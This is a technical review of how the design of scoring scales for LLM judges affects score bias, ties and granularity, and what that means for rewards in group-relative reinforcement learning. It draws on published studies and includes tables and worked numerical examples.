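Reversing a scale breaks the familiar rule that higher is better, which alone might cause a judge to make mistakes. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) keeps that rule and shifts a scale of five whole-number grades from 0–4 to 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. Each shift adds the same constant to every score, so it should not change rank correlation or group-relative advantages.

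Small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families judged news summaries from SummEval. The table gives the Spearman correlation between their scores and human ratings of coherence. The corrected rows use a remedy described below.

| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, corrected | 0.363 | 0.390 | 0.337 | 0.408 |
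| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, corrected | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.426 | 0.398 |

Qwen2.5-14B's correlation falls from 0.468 on the usual 1–5 scale to 0.313 on 2–6, a gap well outside the margins of error. Llama-3.1-8B also does worst on 2–6, but it does best on 3–7, so no single scale is best for both models.

Part of the explanation is that the judges favour particular digits. On 2–6, the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave mostly 4s, and the Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion gave mostly 2s. These preferences partly persist when a digit's meaning changes. For example, 4 is the second-best grade on 1–5, the middle grade on 2–6 and the second-worst on 3–7. Fujinuma counted unreadable answers as the lowest grade, which may have increased the number of 2s recorded for the Qwen models. But Qwen models of all three sizes also favoured 2 on 0–4, where it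 isn't the lowest grade.

Fujinuma's remedy, contrastive decoding, uses a smaller model from the same family to estimate this preference and then subtracts it. For each possible score, the method computes

$$\log p_{\text{main}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}$$

where $p_{\text{main}}$ and $p_{\text{small}}$ are the probabilities that the judge and the smaller model give that score, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The score with the highest result wins.

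Suppose the judge puts 45% on a score of 4 and 35% on 5, while the smaller model puts 70% on 4 and 10% on 5. Without the correction, the judge would answer 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the formula amounts to dividing each of the judge's probabilities by the square root of the smaller model's. That gives 0.54 for 4 and 1.11 for 5, so the answer becomes 5. The correction treats the smaller model's high probability on 4 as a sign of bias and lowers 4 relative to 5.

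The correction raised the average correlation over the four ranges from 0.344 to 0.375 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.392 to 0.438 for Qwen2.5-14B. It also roughly halved the gap in correlation between each model's best and worst ranges. But it lowered Llama's correlation on the two ranges where that correlation had been highest, 0–4 and 3–7.

The method works only if the smaller model shares the judge's bias but not too much of its judgment. When Fujinuma paired Qwen2.5-14B with the 7-billion-parameter model instead of the 3-billion one, the correlation on the 1–5 scale dropped from 0.470 to 0.282. The method also requires access to both models' probabilities, which rules out many commercial judges, and developers have to tune $\lambda$ on examples with human ratings. Running a second model takes extra computation unless the developer already uses one to speed up generation. All these judges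 had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence of how strongly a shift would affect the best current models.

### Ranges with unusual ends

Scores from a newer judge, GPT-5-mini, also changed when the range shifted, especially when the range ended at unusual values. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), it scored 2,284 responses on thirteen scales. The responses covered mathematics, science, programming, general requests and prompts with explicit formatting rules. After all scores were converted to 0–100, 9.6% of those from the 0–10 scale differed by more than 10 points from the same response's score on the 0–5 scale. The share was 10.7% for the 0–100 scale and 24.0% for a scale from 0.74 to 1.48.

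These figures are not corrected for ordinary variation between runs. In the scale-reversal tests, GPT-5-mini changed its score on 17% to 36% of items when it simply repeated the task. How far the figure for 0.74–1.48 exceeds those for the other ranges is therefore more informative than the 24% itself.

The scale of 6.2 to 7.2 had the largest effect, with 81.5% of converted scores differing by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–100 scale. GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of responses a 7.0, as if that were the maximum, but a 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. The scale of 1.3 to 2.04 had a much smaller effect, with 12.1% of scores differing by that much, because the 2.0 that the judge often gave is close to the top of the scale.

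A developer who required 90 out of 100 would fail every response that received a 7.0. But in a group-relative update, the 20-point loss would cancel if it were the same for every response in the group. The danger for training is that the judge gives the same 7.0 to responses it would have scored differently on an ordinary scale.

Judges also differed greatly. On science and mathematics questions, the share of scores that moved more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 12.7% for GPT-5.4, but 94% for Llama-3.1-70B. Using Korean instructions when GPT-5-mini judged English programming answers also raised the share on the 0.74–1.48 scale from 19% to 47%.

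### Decimals and negative numbers

Jo and colleagues varied a scale's range, whether it included negative numbers, and whether it allowed any number or only whole numbers. They found that changing one of these features moved scores by about a tenth of the range. On average, all three had effects of similar size.

Rounding accounts for much of the format effect on the shortest scales but little of it on the longest. If scores were spread evenly over the range, rounding them to three grades would move them by an average of 0.125 of the range, and the observed shift was 0.146. With 21 grades, rounding would move them by only 0.0125, but the observed shift was 0.078. The rest includes ordinary variation between runs as well as any real response to the format, and Jo and colleagues could not separate the two because they had no repeat runs.

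The effects depended heavily on what the judge was rating. Changing one feature of the scale moved 8% to 10% of film reviews rated for sentiment to a different third of the scale, along with 13% to 15% of news sentences rated for political leaning and 29% to 40% of online comments rated for toxicity. For toxicity, whether the scale included negative numbers mattered most. When the scale allowed any number, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the most toxic third if negative numbers were included and 12% to 22% if they were not.

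Jo and colleagues think the models treated 0 as "not toxic" even when the scale continued below it. A neutral zero makes sense for sentiment and political leaning, which run between two opposites, but toxicity runs from none to a great deal. The prompt assigned the lowest score to text without toxicity, but the models seem to have followed the usual meaning of zero instead.

The human labels in this dataset record how many raters called a comment toxic, not how toxic it was, so they can't show which scores are right. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did have human ratings of severity. The bias they found on the −3 to 3 scale was toward overrating toxicity, and it shrank when longer prompts described each value, although those prompts also contained more examples.

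People respond to negative numbers in a similar way. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, who kept the words at both ends of a scale the same but numbered it either 0 to 10 or −5 to 5. Respondents chose the lower half less often when its numbers were negative. With negative numbers, they took the low end to mean the presence of an opposite quality instead of the absence of the quality in question. In 2007, Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad found that numbering a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 instead of 1 to 7 shifted answers toward the positive end.

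When scores are used as rewards, the main problem may be lost granularity. If a judge treats 0 as the lowest sensible score on a whole-number scale from −5 to 5, it uses only six of the eleven grades, and more responses will tie. Negative numbers seem less harmful when the judge rates how good an answer is, since bad and good are natural opposites. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, 11.3% of GPT-5-mini's scores on −5 to 5 differed by more than 10 points from its scores on 0–5, close to the 10.7% of its scores on 0–100 that did.

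### Letters, numerals and the order of descriptions

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept five grades and their descriptions but replaced the digits 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. In separate tests, they kept the digits but listed the descriptions in the prompt from 5 down to 1 or in random order. The five judge models ran at temperature 0.

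The table shows results on BiGGen-Bench for the strongest and the smallest of these judges. "Changed" is the share of scores that differ from those under the normal prompt, and the correlation is Spearman's correlation with human ratings.

| Prompt | GPT-4o: changed | GPT-4o: correlation | Qwen3-8B: changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, listed 1 to 5 | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
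| Digits, listed 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Digits, random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

Listing the descriptions from 5 to 1 changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores but slightly raised their correlation with human ratings. Most of the changes were by a single grade, and some brought the judge closer to the human rating, so unstable scores aren't necessarily less accurate on average. However, a policy could receive different rewards for the same response after a seemingly cosmetic edit to the prompt.

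Li, Dou and colleagues also did not rerun unchanged prompts, so ordinary variation between runs can't be subtracted from their results. On the same benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that 3% to 19% of each of their seven judges' scores changed when the prompt stayed the same. This variation could account for some of GPT-4o's 16.5% with Roman numerals, but it is unlikely to explain Qwen3-8B's 46%.

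Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional scales, such as ones that list the best grade first or use letters, but the evidence for this is thin. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, listing the descriptions from 5 to 1 raised the correlation in eight of ten cases, but never by more than 0.032. On the other two, which used GPT-4.1's scores as the reference, it lowered the correlation in seven of ten. The effect of letters and Roman numerals varied between judges. Developers could test several versions on responses with human ratings, but they have no general reason to expect letters to work better than digits.

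The effect of replacing numbers with phrases also varies by model. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), language models rated aspects of their own experience of a task, such as how pleasant it was, on a scale from 1 to 10 and then with ten phrases. Larger models, including versions of Claude and GPT, gave more consistent answers across the two formats. These were self-assessments, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model grades someone else's work.

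### How many points need a label

A prompt can describe none of the points on a scale, only the two ends, or every point. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested these options on BiGGen-Bench, where GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5. Each prompt normally contained a general criterion, a description of all five grades and a reference answer worth a 5. The study averaged five scores for each response and correlated the averages with human ratings.

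Removing the descriptions of scores 2, 3 and 4 made little difference. The version that described only 1 and 5 had a slightly higher correlation than any other, and the judges remained about as consistent from run to run. Judges seem able to infer the middle of a five-point scale when its ends are clearly described.

Removing the general criterion along with all five descriptions lowered the correlations more, from 0.666 to 0.591 for GPT-4o and from 0.641 to 0.555 for Llama. This doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the removal also took out the statement of what to assess. When the general criterion stayed in the prompt, consistency between runs remained high even with few or no descriptions of the grades.

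This is the most direct test of labelling for judges, but it is modest evidence, covering only two models from 2024 and one benchmark. The judges also saw a reference answer illustrating a 5, which may have made the written labels less necessary. The correlations pool responses to many prompts, whereas a reward has to separate responses to the same prompt. Descriptions of the middle grades could matter more when comparing responses to the same prompt, particularly if most of a policy's responses fall between the ends of the scale.

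An example can also serve as a label, and it can affect scores more than a description does. Li, Dou and colleagues found that adding a reference answer worth a 5 changed 35% to 49% of scores, more than most changes to the digits or the order did. It also gave some of the best correlations with human ratings. But when the reference answer was worth 1, 2, 3 or 4, several judges tended to give other responses that same score. A worked example of a middle grade may therefore pull scores toward that grade.

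The choice of numbers still matters when a prompt includes detailed criteria. Jo and colleagues added a table of criteria to half their prompts, and the average shift between scales changed by less than 0.01. In the survey experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, the numbers also changed people's answers, even though the words at both ends stayed the same. That experiment didn't vary how many points had labels, so it doesn't show whether people, like the two judges, can do without descriptions of the middle grades.

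Labelling the top point can greatly reduce the problems with unusual ranges. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* compared two additions to GPT-5-mini's prompt. One listed every permitted score (for example, 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2). The other told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent response. The table shows the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale.

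| Responses | Plain range | Permitted scores listed | Top score labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

The label worked best where a response can be plainly correct. For general requests, the judge still had to decide what counted as excellent, and most scores remained far from those on 0–5. The comparison measures only how well the two scales match, not whether the label made the scores more accurate.

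A generous label for the top score makes a reward less useful for training. With the label, 95.4% of the mathematics responses received the maximum, compared with 72.4% when the prompt only listed the permitted scores. If responses reached the maximum independently at those rates, all eight responses in a group would receive it 69% of the time with the label and 8% without it. Many of the mathematics responses probably deserved full marks, but a policy learns nothing from a group in which every response gets them. Kim and colleagues used a stricter label in their scale-reversal prompts, reserving the top grade for responses in which the judge could hardly find a flaw.

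## Which scores judges give in practice

A judge that may give any score from 0 to 100 usually gives only a few of them. Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 ratings that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to news summaries on a 1–100 scale. Most fell between 70 and 100, and 90 and 95 were especially common. Scores such as 92 were rare, and the models hardly used the range from 1 to 60. School grades often don't fall in that range either, so the models may have learned this pattern from human grading.

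In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) found a similar tendency toward round numbers when a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, with grades clustering on multiples of five. Across all their datasets, the most common score was 65, well below the peaks for news summaries. The tendency toward round numbers therefore seems more general than the tendency toward high ones.

### How many grades a 0–100 scale is worth

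Newer judges still give mostly round numbers. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B score 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts at temperature 0. On the 0–100 scale, each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores. Multiples of five made up 75% of Nemotron's scores, 96% of Qwen's and 99.6% of DeepSeek's. Four scores (45, 65, 75 and 85) accounted for 70% of DeepSeek's ratings.

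Counting the different scores overstates effective granularity, because a score that appears once counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues instead use

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of responses that get score $k$. The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen responses tie, so $D_2$ is the number of equally common grades that would produce the same tie rate. If a judge gives the five grades of a 1–5 scale 5%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, the tie rate is 33.5% and $D_2$ is 3.0. This measure also depends less on sample size. In a random third of the data, the number of different scores DeepSeek used fell from 37 to about 28, but its $D_2$ stayed at 7.0.

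The table gives the range across the three judges. The last column is the share of prompts where two or more responses tied for the highest score.

| Scale | Possible scores | Effective number of grades | Tie for best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1–5 | 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0–100 | 101 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

Going from 1–5 to 0–100 multiplied the number of possible scores by about twenty but the effective number of grades by only 1.7 to 3. The extra grades carried some information. The highest-scoring response, with ties broken at random, matched GPT-4's top-rated response for 54% to 62% of prompts on 0–100, 48% to 58% on 1–5, and 48% to 51% with pass/fail. However, GPT-4's ratings are not human ratings, and the judges may share some of its preferences.

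A common version of Kendall's coefficient corrects for these ties, so it can be high even when a judge gives the same score to responses of different quality. Suppose the true order of three responses, from best to worst, is A, B, C, and a pass/fail judge passes A and B but fails C. The corrected coefficient is 0.82, although breaking the tie at random would put B above A half the time. By the corrected coefficient, pass/fail was the best format for two of the three judges.

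### Four patterns in one response group

Judges can use a scale unevenly in several ways, which affect training differently. In the table below, an exact judge gives a different score to each of six responses to the same prompt. The other rows show how judges with four common habits might score the same responses. Advantages are computed as in GRPO.

| Pattern | Scores | Standard deviation | Tie rate | Advantages |
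|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact judge | 22, 38, 47, 52, 74, 93 | 23.3 | 0% | −1.39, −0.70, −0.31, −0.10, 0.84, 1.66 |
| Ceiling effect | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 7.6 | 40% | −1.96, −0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 |
| Crowding at the centre | 40, 50, 50, 50, 50, 60 | 5.8 | 40% | −1.73, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.73 |
| Polarisation | 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 | 40.0 | 40% | −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Round numbers | 20, 40, 50, 50, 70, 90 | 22.1 | 7% | −1.51, −0.60, −0.15, −0.15, 0.75, 1.66 |

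The ceiling effect, crowding and polarisation produce the same tie rate here, but very different variances. With a ceiling effect, the policy learns to avoid the worst responses but not which of the good ones is best. With crowding, it learns only from the two extremes. The polarised judge's scores have the highest variance, yet it makes no more distinctions than a pass/fail judge. A response in its low group scores 80 points lower than one in its high group, and these scores produce the largest updates if training doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

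Rounding does the least harm in this group because the responses' true scores are far apart. If the true scores were instead 86, 87, 88, 89, 91 and 92, rounding to the nearest ten would turn all six into 90. Crowding scores into a narrower range is harmless under GRPO if it shrinks every gap by the same proportion and creates no ties.

### Mostly top marks

GPT-5-mini shows a strong ceiling effect. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim and colleagues found that it gave the maximum to 78.9% of 2,284 responses on the 0–5 scale, so the tie rate was at least 62% and the effective number of grades was at most 1.6. Many of the responses were correct answers to mathematics or science questions and may have deserved a 5. But scores were also high for Arena-Hard's general requests, averaging 97.4 out of 100 when converted from the 0–5 scale and 93.3 when given on a 0–100 scale. GPT-5-mini wrote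 all these responses itself, which may have made its scores more generous.

### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found the opposite pattern in a medical test, where models tended to avoid the lowest and highest scores. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The test set had about 100 drawings for each human score. GPT-5 gave a score of 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a score of 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet used the end scores even less.

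GPT-5 erred toward the centre of the scale on 34.0% of drawings, compared with 25.6% for a vision model trained on thousands of scored clocks. Some of these errors are inevitable, because a true 0 can only be scored correctly or too high. The usual summary figures don't show this difference, since GPT-5 came within one point of the human score for 92% of drawings and the trained model for 91%.

Avoiding extreme scores doesn't fully explain GPT-5's ratings. It gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people had scored 4, but to only 22 that people had scored 5. A judge that was only reluctant to give the top score would still give it more often to the better drawings, but a 5 from GPT-5 barely distinguished one group from the other.

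Zhang and colleagues tested two possible causes. They removed the medical language from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious, but this made the scores worse. Adding 30 example drawings, five for each grade, raised the share of true 5s that got a 5 from 22% to 52%, but the share of true 0s that got a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. The examples didn't change the scale, so much of the problem at the top of the scale seems to have been that GPT-5 lacked a clear standard for telling a 4 from a 5.

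### Two scores out of twenty-one

Claude Haiku 4.5 is an extreme case of polarisation. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), 26 language models and three trained examiners graded answers to Thai bar-exam questions from 0 to 10 in half points. Haiku gave 3.5 to nine of the 15 answers that everyone graded and 7.5 to the other six. Its written explanations were still coherent legal analyses.

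Five of those answers were to the same question, so they resemble a response group. On the second question, Haiku scored four answers 3.5 and one 7.5. The advantages would be −0.5 for each of the four and 2 for the other, the same as with a pass/fail verdict.

The grading rules may explain this. Judges first choose one of eight quality levels, each with its own score range, and then a score within that range. The range is 2 to 5 for a correct conclusion with some valid reasoning and 7 to 8 for a correct conclusion with good reasoning, so the midpoints are 3.5 and 7.5. On a larger set of 150 answers, Haiku also gave a few scores of 1.5 and 5.5, which are the midpoints of two other levels. It may therefore have chosen a level and automatically given its midpoint. But the other models had the same rules, so the prompt can't be the only cause.

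### Whether the middle grades do any work

Rasch analysis, a method from educational testing, can show whether each step on a scale has a use. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, that rated up to 5,990 social media comments for hate speech. The questionnaire has ten items, such as whether a comment is insulting or calls for violence. Nine of them have five possible answers. The model is

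$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

where $P_k$ is the probability of grade $k$, $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how hard the item is to endorse, and $\alpha$ is the rater's severity. The last term, $\tau_k$, is the threshold between grade $k-1$ and grade $k$. On a scale that works as intended, each threshold is higher than the one before it, so each grade in turn becomes the most likely as comments get more hateful.

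On a scale with grades 0, 1 and 2 and thresholds of −1 and 1, a comment for which $\theta - \delta - \alpha$ is 0 gets the three grades with probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21%. If the thresholds are 1 and −1, the probabilities are 42%, 16% and 42%, and the middle grade is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment is. Disordered thresholds mean that raters tend to skip the middle grade, as they would on a polarised scale, not that a 1 is worse than a 0.

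The thresholds were in order for four items, including respect and humiliation, slightly out of order for insult and status, and in no consistent order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Yet the nine models agreed well on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, so raters can agree with one another without using the middle of the scale much.

Human raters had the same difficulty with these items. When earlier researchers built the scale from human ratings, they merged the five answers for dehumanisation, violence and genocide into two. Such questions may not allow for many degrees, since a comment usually either calls for genocide or doesn't. Merging grades makes the scale easier to interpret, but it can't add distinctions for a policy to learn from. The analysis estimated one set of thresholds for all nine models together, so a particular judge could use the grades better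 or worse than the group does as a whole.

### Severity and halo in essay grading

A judge's typical scores also depend on how harsh it is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The scale has only 26 possible totals because it adds up five criteria, each scored from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference for Llama-3.3-70B to 189 below it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Despite this 219-point spread, the judges' correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

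Such constant differences cancel out under GRPO but matter with a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges. Correcting the judge's average score with 100 human-scored essays cut that figure to 10%, though it then wrongly passed 16%.

The judges also scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this apparent compression of the scale is due to regression to the mean. The essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human graded too harshly, so almost any other grader would score them higher. Sunkavalli checked this with four sets of English essays that each had two human scores, using one score to sort the essays and the other to measure the judges' errors. The compression held up in two sets,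 disappeared in one and reversed in one. Judges therefore compress the scale on some tasks, but not in general.

A related problem is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an essay influences its score on every criterion. The study's planned comparison suggested that judges had a stronger halo effect than trained human graders, but it compared scores from two different exams. When the judges graded the same English essays as the human graders on the same criteria, the judges had the weaker effect. On one set of essays, the median halo measure for judges was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human graders. On another set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not planned.

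In a checklist, the halo effect widens the spread of total scores without adding independent judgments. Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the median halo measure from 0.31 to 0.16 among the six cheapest judges.

### Variation across prompts and within a group

Most of these distributions pool responses to many prompts. The total variance of a judge's scores splits into two parts:

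$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{all scores}) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{group means}) + \text{average variance within groups}$$

GRPO uses only the variation in scores among responses to the same prompt. If every response to one prompt gets 30, every response to a second gets 60 and every response to a third gets 90, the pooled scores have a standard deviation of 24.5, but the scores within each prompt's group don't vary. The pooled distribution would look the same if each group contained an equal mix of 30s, 60s and 90s.

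GPT-5-mini gave a 5 to 78.9% of responses, but how often all eight responses in a group get a 5 depends on how those scores are spread across prompts. If every response independently had a 78.9% chance of a 5, all eight would get a 5 in about 15% of groups. If some prompts always earned a 5 and the others never did, that would happen in about 79% of groups.

The "reliability illusion" that Li and colleagues described has a similar cause, since tasks with fairly objective answers dominate the pooled variance. Gondara and colleagues often found ties for best response, which may be another sign that responses to the same prompt get similar scores. If scores were independent and spread evenly over seven to ten grades, the top score would be tied in about 19% to 27% of groups of four, but the observed rate was 40% to 47%. Some of the excess arises because judges favour certain high scores, and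 some probably arises because responses to the same prompt are alike.

Differences between prompts don't always account for most of the variance. They made up only 3.5% of it in the Brazilian essays, because students of very different ability answered each prompt. For one judge grading one prompt, the remaining variance comes from differences between essays that the judges share (13,716), that judge's own reactions to particular essays (3,471) and random variation between runs (1,877). The shared part is 72% of the sum of these three. A policy's responses to one prompt are usually much more alike than essays by different students. If the shared variance were a tenth as large and the rest stayed the same, it would make up only 20%, and most of the variation in the reward would be specific to one judge or one run.

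### Missing information and missing grades

A judge may give two responses the same score because the scale has no grade between them, or because it can't identify the better one. Adding grades can help only in the first case.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) provides evidence of the second. Four small open models rated answers to 1,500 questions testing truthfulness, general knowledge and science, using a 1–5 scale with a description for every grade. For each question, the models rated a known correct answer and a known wrong one, each with and without the correct answer in the prompt.

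| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average score, wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers scored 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

The gap more than doubled, although the scale still had five points. Even without being given the correct answer, the judges could have scored every right answer 5 and every wrong one 1, but they often failed to distinguish them. Different wording could also explain some of the change, because the grade descriptions were written for judging without the correct answer. These judges have at most 9 billion parameters, and a stronger model would depend less on being given the correct answer to such questions.

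For a reward, the drop in errors matters more than the wider gap, since GRPO rescales the gap. When the correct answer was not provided to the judge, 27% of right answers scored 3 or lower and could easily tie with or lose to a wrong answer. A 0–100 scale would let a judge express its doubt more finely, but it would not supply the correct answer.

A judge can also identify the flaws in an answer and still score it highly. In the Thai bar exam, GPT-5.4 Mini gave between 7.5 and 8 to three answers that divided the examiners, one of whom gave them 1 or 2. In its explanations, the model described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it gave high marks because the conclusion was correct. The scale already allowed lower scores, so a clearer instruction to penalise bad reasoning would probably have helped more than adding grades.

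In other cases the scale is too coarse, as whole numbers from 1 to 5 seem to have been for GPT-4's ratings of summaries. A developer can check for this by showing the judge pairs of responses it scored equally, in both orders, and asking which is better. If the judge consistently picks the same response and people agree with the choice, a finer scale or a finer way of reading the score could help. If its choice changes with the order, a reference answer or a better judge is more likely to help.

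## Finer scores from probabilities and repeated judgments

A developer whose scale is too coarse can often get finer scores without adding grades, either by using the judge's probabilities for the possible scores or by averaging several judgments.

### When both responses print a 5

The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) illustrates this with two short stories written for the same request. On a 1–5 scale, the judge prints a 5 for both stories, but their expected scores are 3.84 and 3.31. The probabilities below are invented to match those results.

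| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Printed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 10% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 48% | 5 | 3.84 |
| Story B | 20% | 15% | 14% | 16% | 35% | 5 | 3.31 |

If these two stories formed a response group in GRPO, the printed scores would give both an advantage of 0, so the policy would learn nothing from them. Expected scores would give story A an advantage of 1 and story B an advantage of −1.

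The method works even with pass/fail verdicts, where the expected score is the probability of a pass. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes this by dividing the total probability of tokens that mean "yes" by the total for tokens that mean "yes" or "no". Suppose a judge would pass four responses with probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55. The most likely verdict for each is a pass, so all four get the same score if only that verdict is used. Using the probabilities as scores gives advantages of 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37.

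Such a score also takes little compute to produce. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a labelling system at LinkedIn that reads the score from a single pass over the prompt, before the model generates any text.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) made early use of expected scores for judges in *G-EVAL*. They had noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale, often dominated a judge's scores, and that judges gave whole numbers even when prompted for decimals. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so they sampled 20 scores for each summary and averaged them.

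On the SummEval summaries, this raised GPT-4's Spearman correlation with human ratings on all four qualities, by 0.006 to 0.036. GPT-3.5, whose probabilities Liu, Iter and colleagues could read, gained 0.025 to 0.085. GPT-4's Kendall coefficients fell slightly, but the researchers consider that comparison unfair because the whole-number scores contain so many ties.

### Expected score against most likely score

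Wang and colleagues tested the method more widely. They used GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as judges, and tested them on pairs of responses from RewardBench and MT-Bench. Each pair had a label, from people or from the benchmark, showing which response was better. A judge earned a full point for scoring the better response higher and half a point for a tie.

The expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, some of which used prompts that showed the judge both responses at once. When the judge scored each response separately on a 1–9 scale, as a reward usually requires, the expected score was more accurate in 33 of 40 comparisons. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for this separate scoring, with and without a short written explanation before the score.

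| Judge | Most likely, no explanation | Expected, no explanation | Most likely, with explanation | Expected, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored responses without an explanation, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected score was higher for the better response 72% of the time. A tie counts as half a point, so raising that to 0.72 on 17% of pairs adds about 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. On the remaining pairs, the two scoring methods were equally accurate.

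So the probabilities contain information about which response is better, and that information is lost when the judge prints only a single score. Using the probabilities to break ties is more accurate than tossing a coin, which would be right only half the time.

Wang and colleagues also tried lowering a response's expected score when the judge gave some weight to much worse scores. This added only 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama.

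### Nine points or 99

A longer scale might reduce ties. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with scores from 1 to 99. They also included a rounded mean, the expected score rounded to the nearest whole number. The table shows RewardBench results when the judge gives a score without an explanation.

| Judge and reading | Tie rate, 9 points | Tie rate, 99 points | Accuracy, 9 points | Accuracy, 99 points |
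|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most likely score | 17% | 20% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o, rounded mean | 16% | 3% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o, expected score | – | – | 88.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most likely score | 35% | 24% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rounded mean | 26% | 7% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, expected score | – | – | 79.3% | 79.3% |

On a scale with eleven times as many points, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, while ties between rounded means almost disappeared. Much of this is due to the judges' tendency to give round numbers. In a test on MT-Bench with explanations, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five on the 99-point scale an average probability of 3.6%, and each of its neighbours only 0.2%. The most likely score is therefore nearly always a multiple of five, and most of the added points go unused.

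Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 22%, 42% and 36% to scores of 80, 85 and 90 for one response, and 40%, 45% and 15% for another. If it prints the most likely score, both responses get 85. The expected scores, 85.7 and 83.75, still differ when rounded to 86 and 84. On a 9-point scale, where each grade covers eleven of these points, both would round to 8.

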